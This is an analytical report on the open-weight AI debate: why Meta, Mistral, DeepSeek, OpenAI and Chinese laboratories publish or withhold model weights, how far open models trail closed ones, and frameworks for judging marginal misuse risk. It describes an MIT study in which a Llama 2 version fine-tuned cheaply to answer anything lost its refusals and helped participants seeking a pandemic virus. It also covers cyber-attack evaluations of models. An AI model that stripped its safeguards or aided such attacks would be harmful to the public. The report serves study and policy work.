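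Meta also had a commercial reason to publish weights, independent of the leak. It was behind in generative AI and, unlike OpenAI, did not depend on selling access to models. On an earnings call in April, Zuckerberg told analysts that most developers' business models pushed them towards closed models, The Stack reported. If Meta helped create an open ecosystem, he said, much of the industry would standardise on its tools and help improve them. By June he had not committed to releasing the next model, but he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the internal discussion was mostly about how to release it, according to The Decoder.

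Without the leak, Meta would still have seen some of the demand. Stanford, which had the weights with Meta's approval, built Alpaca by fine-tuning the smallest version on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. But far fewer companies would have tried LLaMA and asked for more, and the opponents inside Meta could still have argued that vetting worked. The leak probably led Meta to decide earlier and offer more generous terms. It is less likely to have changed Meta's basic stance, because Meta had never been set on closed models.

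### Free models as a business

Three former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers founded Mistral AI in Paris in spring 2023, and that September the company published Mistral 7B under the Apache 2.0 licence. The model outperformed the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark the company tried, according to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024). Mistral argued that community development was the surest way to fight censorship and bias, but this argument did not address deliberate misuse, and the company said at launch that the chat version had no moderation mechanism. Two years earlier, EleutherAI had written a long defence of releasing a weaker model. When Mistral began selling a larger model in February 2024, it did not publish the weights, which suggests that the free model had served partly as advertising.

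Meta went further in July 2024 by releasing the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. Zuckerberg's accompanying essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, mixes commercial and safety arguments that are better judged separately.

Zuckerberg's commercial case for open release did not depend on whether the models were safe. Apple and Google control the app stores through which Meta reaches its users, and he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed AI in the same way. Open release would attract developers whose improvements Meta could use, and it would cost Meta little because, as Goldman quotes him, it "doesn't undercut our revenue". Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, thought Meta was trying to make models so cheap that no competitor could monopolise them. Abhishek Nagaraj, who teaches at Berkeley's business school, was less sure how Meta would benefit and called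 this "the big puzzle". The company expected to spend up to $40 billion that year on capital projects of all kinds.

On safety, Zuckerberg separated accidents from deliberate misuse. He expected open models to cause fewer accidents because many outsiders could examine them. Such examination helps only if the outsiders can find the faults and users install a corrected version.

Zuckerberg proposed assessing the risk of misuse by individuals and small groups by comparing a model with what people can already find through a search engine. Meta reported such tests for Llama 3, in which volunteers planning fictional chemical or biological attacks did not do significantly better with the model than with the internet alone. This is better evidence than earlier developers had offered, but it covers only one generation of models. Zuckerberg added that if future models did help attackers, large institutions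 with more computing power could use open models to keep those attackers in check, but he gave no evidence that defenders would be fast enough.

He also argued that hostile states' spies could steal withheld weights anyway, so withholding them would mainly deprive allies, small companies and universities. However, a state that steals a model has little reason to give it to ordinary criminals, so withholding even poorly guarded weights may still keep them from most people.

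These safety arguments would apply to any developer, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which sold access to their models, kept their best ones closed on safety grounds. Each side's position on safety thus matched its business interests. A year later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* that Zuckerberg now wanted Meta to be selective about what it open-sourced because of the risks of more advanced AI.

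### Who had to prove what

In 2019 OpenAI waited for evidence of low misuse before publishing each larger version of GPT-2. By early 2024 a developer could instead ask its critics for evidence of risk. Stability AI's head of public policy did so in a guest post for IEEE Spectrum, while the United States was preparing a public inquiry into models with widely available weights. He wrote that governments should assess three things before restricting such models: the initial risk, the risk that remains after legal and technical safeguards, and the consequences of a wrong decision. He pointed out that nobody yet had a framework for telling whether open models posed a serious and unmitigated risk of catastrophic misuse.

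He was right about the gap, but it also meant that developers could not show that their models were safe. Since neither side could measure the risk, the result depended on who had to prove their case. By then, so many strong models were public that anyone who wanted to restrict the next one had to explain what difference the restriction would make.

The popularity of open models strengthened their developers' position. By late 2024 people had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times, and Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI told Goldman that over 90 percent of the open models in use were based on Llama. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds AI safety work, objected to releasing "ever more powerful versions" of open language models, but not to open models as such. He could not infer from the mild consequences of publishing GPT-J or Llama 2 what a much more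 capable model would do.

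## Why did American firms change course after DeepSeek-R1?

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced its own reasoning model, o1, four months earlier, but kept the weights closed and hid most of the intermediate steps. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, and o1 solved 79.2 percent. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that allows any use, including selling the model and training other models on its output.

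Only six months before R1, Meta had published a model close to the best closed ones. OpenAI then moved ahead with o1, but within months DeepSeek, a company few people outside China had heard of, closed much of the gap. DeepSeek also published its method. It trained an early version, R1-Zero, through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards answers it can check, such as the solution to an equation. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers therefore started again with thousands of examples written in a conversational style and repeated the reinforcement learning. They then fine-tuned the model on selected answers and ordinary writing tasks, and used a second round of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and less harmful. Competitors could copy this method as well as download the model.

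### Why Chinese developers publish their best models

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China, and had never been money. He also thought that keeping a model closed protects a lead only briefly, and that publishing helps a company recruit engineers because it earns them respect.

The chip shortage is a reason to publish because a developer with few processors can't serve customers worldwide. If it publishes the weights, hosting companies run the model on their own hardware. Publishing also wins users abroad who won't send confidential data to a server in China but will run a Chinese model on their own machines. Outside programmers can improve the software too. Moonshot AI released three pieces of its training infrastructure with Kimi K3, as Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3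 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

Chinese officials encourage open-weight releases. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) praised Kimi K3 two days after Moonshot announced it and nine days before anyone could download it. Official praise makes publishing a model more attractive to a company, but it isn't evidence that the government ordered the release.

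None of these reasons concerns safety, and most depend on the company earning money in some other way. Judging by its licences, Moonshot seems to have become less willing to let others profit freely. It published Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, in July 2025 under a lightly altered MIT licence. The one addition, quoted by Willison (2026), required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2". For K3, a large company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot.

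### From Llama to Qwen

K2 was one of many Chinese releases that month. Willison (2025) listed new models from Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and concluded that Chinese laboratories now made the best open-weight models. Moonshot's K3, unveiled a year later, had 2.8 trillion parameters. The next largest open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, had 1.6 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open AI model*.

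Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted downloads of about 1,500 language models from Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026 the Chinese total was 1.15 billion and the American total 723 million. Qwen alone had 942 million and Llama 476 million. (Meta's own figure for Llama was already above 600 million in late 2024, but Lambert and Brand start in November 2023, leave out other sites and filter suspicious spikes from the earlier data.)

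Downloads are a rough guide to use. An automated test may download the same small model thousands of times, while a bank may download a large model once and run it for a year. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of all downloads and for most of Qwen's lead. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek has 47 percent of downloads.

Data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted models, measure use more directly and show the same shift. Chinese models' share of the text that open-weight models processed there rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to a reported zero that August, which means only that no Llama model was among the ten most used.

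Google, Meta and OpenAI also lost ground to community groups and unaffiliated developers, not just to Chinese developers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues, 2025) found this in a study of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models of every kind. The trend in favour of Qwen has continued, however. Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 up to mid-August, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026).

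### OpenAI publishes a second-best model

Eleven days after R1 appeared, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about releasing model weights. Altman answered that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. In the rest of his answer, which people usually omit, he said that some of his colleagues disagreed and that the matter was not OpenAI's highest priority (Willison, 2025).

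In August 2025, about six months after DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The two models have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters and were released under the Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI had postponed the release over the summer for further safety tests, and Altman pointed out that nobody could take the weights back once they were published.

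OpenAI said it wanted to help people and organisations that could not afford closed models, and to give developers an American alternative built on democratic values. The second reason makes sense only if developers would otherwise be likely to use Chinese models. Programmers had wanted an open equivalent of GPT-3 since 2020 and OpenAI had not released one, so competition from DeepSeek and Qwen probably influenced the timing more than any change of principle did.

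The release took few sales from OpenAI. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger closed model, but a company that insists on running AI on its own machines would not have bought access to GPT-5 for that work. The free model might win such a customer back from Qwen. OpenAI also used its announcement of the free model to recommend its paid API to anyone who needed image input or built-in tools.

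OpenAI's gpt-oss release succeeded in attracting users. By May 2026 people had downloaded the larger gpt-oss model 37.8 million times, about six times as often as the next most downloaded model between 100 and 250 billion parameters in Lambert and Brand's list. OpenAI's few open-weight models also drew more monthly downloads than all of Mistral's combined.

### Meta closes its best model, then publishes it

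Meta changed course first, moving away from open release. In April 2025 it released Llama 4, which disappointed many users, and in July Zuckerberg called for more caution about open-sourcing. A year earlier, he had argued that open source would keep power from concentrating in a few companies (Fortune, 2025).

Meta's next model, Muse Spark, was closed. The company's new Superintelligence Labs launched it in April 2026 after what Meta called a "ground-up overhaul" of its AI work. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg promised some later Muse models would be open. *Life After Llama* reports that Muse Spark led on some health and image benchmarks but was weaker at programming and at carrying out long tasks on its own. Businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic for both of these abilities, among others.

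In August 2026 Meta changed course again. It published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a laptop, under Apache 2.0, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg returned to his 2024 argument in an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, which calls it "inherently problematic" to think that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe. He also opposed restricting foreign open models and wanted Washington to remove obstacles for American ones, so that the best open models would be American.

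PPC Land, a trade publication for advertisers, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising". Advertising brings Meta $59.36 billion a quarter, which lets it give models away, as it did with Llama. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta also hoped to regain momentum and reassure investors after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

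A changing view of the risk doesn't easily explain both of Meta's reversals. In July 2025 Meta was spending heavily to build a leading model and had good reason to keep the option of selling it. By August 2026 its closed model had not caught up, and publishing it gave developers a reason to choose Meta. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg did add a safeguard, an independent board that can approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether Meta meets them. The board could eventually make a refusal to publish more credible.

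Meta released the larger model on 15 October. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) described a model with 816 billion parameters and a licence that lets many, but not all, businesses use it free. Meta said it had given the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model met the release thresholds in the company's own safety framework. It published detailed results with the weights and promised a full evaluation report soon.

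### Did Chinese developers copy closed models?

Days after R1's release, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek might have trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to build competing models this way. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By August OpenAI and Anthropic had both lobbied Washington for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

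DeepSeek denied part of this. In material accompanying the version of the R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that they had not deliberately added text from OpenAI's models to the training data for R1's base model. They conceded that the web pages they had collected contained many answers written by those models, so the base model could have learned from them indirectly. Outsiders can't check this account because DeepSeek did not publish the training data. They can't check Anthropic's figures either, because only Anthropic has the account records. Both American companies also compete with the developers they accuse.

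Distillation works. Stanford's chatbot Alpaca was an early example, and DeepSeek provided a stronger one when it fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved 72.6 percent of the competition problems mentioned earlier, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen model of that size. Meta made Muse Glimmer by distilling its own closed model, Muse Spark.

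These examples also show the limits of copying. The Qwen model had already been through expensive pre-training, and DeepSeek and Meta had full access to the models they were copying. A competitor using a closed service sees only the final answers if the provider hides the intermediate steps, and the provider can close the competitor's accounts. Keeping the weights closed therefore slows copying and gives the developer some ways to resist it.

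Nobody outside these companies can settle the distillation accusations, but withholding a model's weights does not keep its capabilities closed for long whether or not they are true. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, a closed model's abilities reach the public through its paid service, and American companies could widen the gap by policing their customers better. If the developers do not depend on it, they are reaching similar levels through their own research, and stricter policing would achieve little.

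### The strongest model closed, a weaker one published

By October 2026 the largest American developers that published weights at all mostly did so in the same way.

| Developer | Weights published | Stronger model kept closed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss, August 2025 | GPT-5 |
| xAI | Grok 2.5, August 2025 | Grok 4 |
| Google | Gemma series | Gemini series |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 |
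| Meta | Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Muse Wonder |

Meta came close to breaking the pattern, because Muse Spark 1.2 was the most advanced model it had on the market when Zuckerberg promised the weights in August. By the time Meta published them as Muse Spark Open, it was selling a better one. TRT Haber's *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı* notes that Meta had announced its newest closed model only days earlier, and Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that the stronger Muse Wonder models remained available only through Meta's own services. Muse Spark Open also scored below Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already free, on a programming benchmark (76.4 against 85), though it did better on a test of choosing and using software tools.

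Several American developers don't fit the description. Anthropic sells access to Claude and has not published the weights of any Claude model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes its main OLMo models along with their training data. NVIDIA and IBM also publish their main language models, but NVIDIA sells the chips that run AI models, and IBM sells software and services to businesses. The newer American publishers of open models had about 56 million downloads between them by March 2026, compared with 942 million for Qwen.

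The Chinese company Alibaba does the same. In September 2025 it launched Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, only as a hosted service, while continuing to publish smaller Qwen models. What a company sells therefore predicts what it publishes better than its nationality does. DeepSeek and Moonshot fit this pattern less well, because they sell access to their models but still publish the strongest ones. Moonshot's tighter licence for K3 may be a first step towards withholding its strongest models, as American firms do, or just a way to collect fees from hosting companies while keeping the weights public.

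## How far do open-weight models trail closed ones?

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates published in 2026 range from about three to ten months. Much of the spread comes from researchers testing different skills and measuring the lag in different ways.

The basic calculation is the time between the first closed model reaching a given test score and the first open-weight model reaching it. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, starts from an open model released on date D and finds T, the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as well. The lag, D − T, is how long ago closed models first reached the level of today's open model. It can't show how long open developers will take to match today's best closed model, because they haven't done it yet.

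### One model, four lags

The Chinese developer Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and three groups compared it with earlier closed models. One was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government at the standards agency NIST. CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released on 11 December 2025, about six months (187 days) before GLM-5.2. On cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, CAISI found the model comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released on 5 February 2026, 4.3 months (131 days) before GLM-5.2.

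The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own cyber tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The model again matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but only the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. yaroslavvb got the shortest lag, using the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. The closed models' release dates in the table come from Epoch AI.

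| Test | Closest closed model | Released | GLM-5.2's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Cyber (CAISI), short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 6.1 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 6.7 months |

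For the same model on the same day, the longest lag is about twice the shortest. The method is also too imprecise to justify the decimals. "Similar to" is a judgement about scores with margins of error, and choosing Opus 4.6 instead of GPT-5.2 as the nearest match shortens the lag by eight weeks.

### What the British tests involved

GLM-5.2 performed on par with Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels of AISI's short tasks, which cover skills such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites. AISI used 70 of these tasks for the comparison and gave each model five attempts at each. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could solve 18 of them, and eight usually take a specialist with ten years' practice.

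The long test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

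DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even at release.

From these results, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate is based on two models, and AISI thinks it slightly underestimated what they can do because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

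### Epoch AI's three estimates

Epoch AI has published the best-known series of estimates. In November 2024 it put open models about a year behind closed ones, and Time reported Epoch's finding that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. In October 2025 Epoch estimated an average lag of about three months since January 2023. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch estimated a lag of four months for the period since January 2026. Epoch did not measure the same thing each time, so the apparent steep fall and later small rise may not be real.

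Llama 3.1 405B shows how much the choice of comparison matters. It was 16 months behind GPT-4, but Epoch's October 2025 analysis rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the best closed model when Llama 3.1 405B came out and only about a month older. Both can be true because closed models had gained only about four points on Epoch's index between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an open model that caught up with GPT-4 had nearly caught up with Claude 3.5 Sonnet too.

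The two later estimates both use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, but they average the gap differently. For the October 2025 estimate, Epoch plotted the best closed and best open scores as two lines over time and averaged the horizontal distance between them, so every score level counted equally. For the May 2026 estimate, Edwards and Emberson took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. They then averaged the gaps across days, so every day counted equally. The earlier average also covers almost three years, during which the gap sometimes closed completely, while the later one covers five months.

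Epoch called the 2026 gap slightly larger than the earlier one, but the difference is too small to show that open models fell further behind. The unrounded October estimate was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes the 2026 estimate of four months.

Both methods also set a low bar for catching up. In the 2026 version, Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark results and recalculated the scores. An open model counted as level if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of these trials, so a model that was probably worse could still count as level. If Epoch had required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag would have been six months. That stricter test is closer to what most people would mean by catching up, and its result is closer to the American government's figures. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro in April and put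 it about eight months behind.

### Why the real lag may be longer

Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can study. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions are at least partly secret. It measured how long after the first closed model an open model reached the same score, using score thresholds that were usually 5 points apart. In 2026 the lag was 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

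Some of that difference may come from how evaluators run private tests. To keep the questions secret, they often use open Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty installation can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to material from one of the private tests, FrontierMath, which may have raised its own models' scores. Both problems would exaggerate the lag. The analysis also required many judgements about which comparisons to keep, and Claude Opus 4.7 made most of them before human researchers reviewed its work. The analysis's figure of 8 to 10 months is therefore uncertain, but Epoch AI warns that open models do worse on private tests, so lags measured on public benchmarks are more likely to be too short than too long.

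The measured gap can also be too small because companies don't release everything they build. Epoch can score only models with enough public results, and it notes that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Epoch dates a closed model from its announcement or release, though the developer's staff may have used it for months before that. Missing scores can also make the gap look too large. In October 2025, Epoch had too few results to rate several new open models, and it thought the gap at that time looked larger than it was.

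### Lags differ by field

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is the clearest case of an open-weight model that is close to the best in some fields and far behind in others. When it launched in July 2026, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which builds the visible part of websites and apps, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Arena, the model-ranking company that ran those tests, also placed K3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in its general text ranking.

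Kimi K3's cyber results were much weaker. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated network called "The Last Ones", compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. The institutes also tested models on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The strongest models averaged 20 attacks that let them run any code on the target, and K3 managed none. K3 did complete the whole simulated network in one of ten attempts, so it can attack a small, poorly defended network by itself once it has a way in. The simulation is easier than a real network because it has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

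The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, or training on another model's output, as one possible explanation for this unevenness. The public versions of the closed American models have safeguards against cyber misuse, so a developer copying their answers would collect a lot of website code but few working attacks. Nobody has shown that K3 was trained this way. If it was, a model's coding rank would be a poor guide to its hacking skill.

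The lag differs in other fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, reports that in September 2026 open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. Zhang recounts that in August 2025 OpenAI found gpt-oss-120b only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on biology questions about laboratory troubleshooting and practical know-how. A developer worried about one kind of misuse therefore needs the lag for that field, since an overall average could be too high or too low.

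### Has the lag been shrinking?

In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, calculated that open models' lag behind closed ones on the Intelligence Index would reach zero on 3 December if the trend continued, but he did not take the date seriously (Dborin, 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*). When he repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months.

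Open-weight models still trailed closed ones on 3 December 2026, when *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The most recent estimate for cyber is longer, at 6–7 months. It comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, which compared Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch's cyber index. This estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range from July, but the two used different tests, so it doesn't show that open models had lost ground since then.

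Earlier trends also conflict. AISI saw the cyber lag narrow between 2025 and mid-2026, while the LessWrong analysis found that the general lag was smallest when DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025 and had grown since. Comparisons over several years are especially unreliable. yaroslavvb points out that the Intelligence Index relies on today's hard tests, on which models from 2023 all score so low that their order is mostly noise. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore divides the history into eras and looks at the benchmarks people used in each.

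A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability when closed models are improving fast. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, 18 points below the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65. In June, GLM-5.2 had trailed the leader by nine points. The gap grew partly because the index added tests that Chinese models do worse on.

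In September, Mozilla estimated the lag at three to six months. Tom's Hardware later expected it to grow to as much as nine, citing stronger defences against distillation and tighter American rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, which had reportedly delayed Z.ai's releases. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro a few weeks later doesn't yet support the forecast, but both causes are plausible and would affect the Chinese companies that make the strongest open models.

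### Who can run the strongest open models

All these lags are measured to the date a developer publishes a model, but few people can run the largest models themselves. The research firm RedMonk considered running Kimi K3 locally impractical, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. In August 2025, Epoch estimated a lag of six to twelve months for someone with one gaming card. Zhang cites this estimate as the lag for open-weight models in general, which overstates the delay for anyone with a more powerful machine.

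Paying for hosted access instead is cheap. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Hardware costs therefore mainly limit people who want to use the strongest models without a hosting company keeping records.

Many legitimate users don't need the strongest model. RedMonk argued that a model only has to be good enough for their work, and used the Claude and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as one possible standard. It estimated that open-weight models reached that level in April 2026, or July at the latest, a lag of five to eight months.

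## What does withholding a model achieve when similar ones are public?

Keeping a model's weights private prevents only the misuse that people couldn't carry out as well with another model or tool. If an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding may prevent very little. OpenAI used a version of this argument for GPT-2 in 2019, and it is more persuasive in 2026 because equivalent public models follow quickly. The argument doesn't settle what counts as an equivalent or what happens in the months before one appears.

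A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds, and the absolute risk is the total. Suppose fraudsters already manage 100 successful frauds a month and a new model would raise that to 103. The marginal risk is three frauds a month, which is the most the developer can prevent by withholding the model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk. The counterfactual value of withholding a model also depends on comparing outcomes with and without the release, but it includes what legitimate users lose.

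### The six-step framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a six-step procedure based on how computer security specialists analyze threats. They tried it on two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat and the attackers | Hackers, small groups or states search code for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
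| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Describe existing defences | Layered security, defenders' own scans, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove known images, but the software is everywhere |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Non-experts can use models tuned to depict a particular person; real victims |
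| 5. Ask how easily defences could adapt | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. State assumptions and uncertainties | Defenders keep better tools and invest in using them | Published models stay in use whatever safeguards later ones have |
| Judgement in 2024 | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

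An analyst has to describe the existing risks and defences before claiming that a model makes things worse, because those defences may already be enough. For example, an email filter can block a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it.

The marginal risk of a release also depends on who the attacker is, since a model may add nothing for a state laboratory and a great deal for a student. Zhang found that developers' tests often describe the attacker only vaguely, and proposes specifying the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time.

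Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. The exception dealt with computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. They point out that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but it doesn't show by itself whether open models add risk. Some co-authors worked for Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Mozilla AI, which all had an interest in open models, but the procedure can produce findings that go against that interest, as the judgement on intimate images shows.

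The low rating given to software flaws in 2024 needs redoing because it was based on models that are now far out of date. It also rested on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Kimi K3 has since broken through a whole simulated company network, though that test covers more than finding flaws, so it doesn't prove the old rating wrong.

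Kapoor and colleagues say their framework can't determine whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh added risks against added benefits, it covers only risks that someone has already identified, and it can't make developers and online platforms work together.

### A study with no baseline

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), one of the six incomplete studies, describes an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology where 17 people posed as bioterrorists. Their biology knowledge ranged from none to graduate level. They had to find out from Llama 2 how to obtain the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. The researchers chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to it, and they estimated about a 95 percent chance that it would fail to spread.

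Each participant used Meta's chat version of Llama 2 side by side with a modified version nicknamed "Spicy". A developer had spent about $200 fine-tuning Llama 2 to answer anything, and the researchers had then spent about $20 training that version further on virology papers. Participants had one to three hours and could also search the web.

Meta's version almost always refused openly malicious questions, and the altered version nearly always tried to answer them. Nobody collected enough information to obtain the virus, though one person came very close. The researchers concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models would enable more people to acquire pandemic agents, however good the built-in safeguards were.

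The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning removes refusals cheaply. It can't show how much the altered model helped, because no group worked with the web alone. If the participants had found eight of ten necessary facts on average, for example, and people with only a search engine had found seven, the model would have added one. Kapoor and colleagues criticised the study for lacking this comparison. They also noted that it didn't consider existing defences, such as controls on buying raw materials, or how a lone attacker might proceed without a model. The comparison is especially important because Gopal and colleagues themselves wrote that online resources and scientific papers contain enough information to work out several routes to the virus.

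They anticipated this objection and wrote that a model explains difficult subjects quickly and lets a beginner judge whether a plan is feasible, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". They said they were not claiming that it provides facts nobody could find elsewhere. Their argument is reasonable, and they could have tested it by including a web-only group, for example by comparing how far people in each group got in two hours and how many gave up.

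Two studies from 2024 that Kapoor and colleagues cite compared language models against internet access, and neither found that the models significantly increased access to the information an attacker needs. Meta's tests of Llama 3 that year gave a similar result. These results are weak evidence about models published since. Gopal and colleagues conceded that the models of 2023 were arguably not dangerous enough to justify restriction, so their disagreement with their critics is mostly about future models.

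### A simple model of the value of withholding

The trade-off that the six steps leave out fits in one line:

V = L × (R − W) + D − B

V is the value of withholding. L is the number of months until an equivalent model becomes public by any route, including a leak or theft. R is the monthly harm if the developer releases the model, and W is the monthly harm if it doesn't. D is the value of defences that people build during the delay and would not otherwise have had in time. B is the benefit that legitimate users lose.

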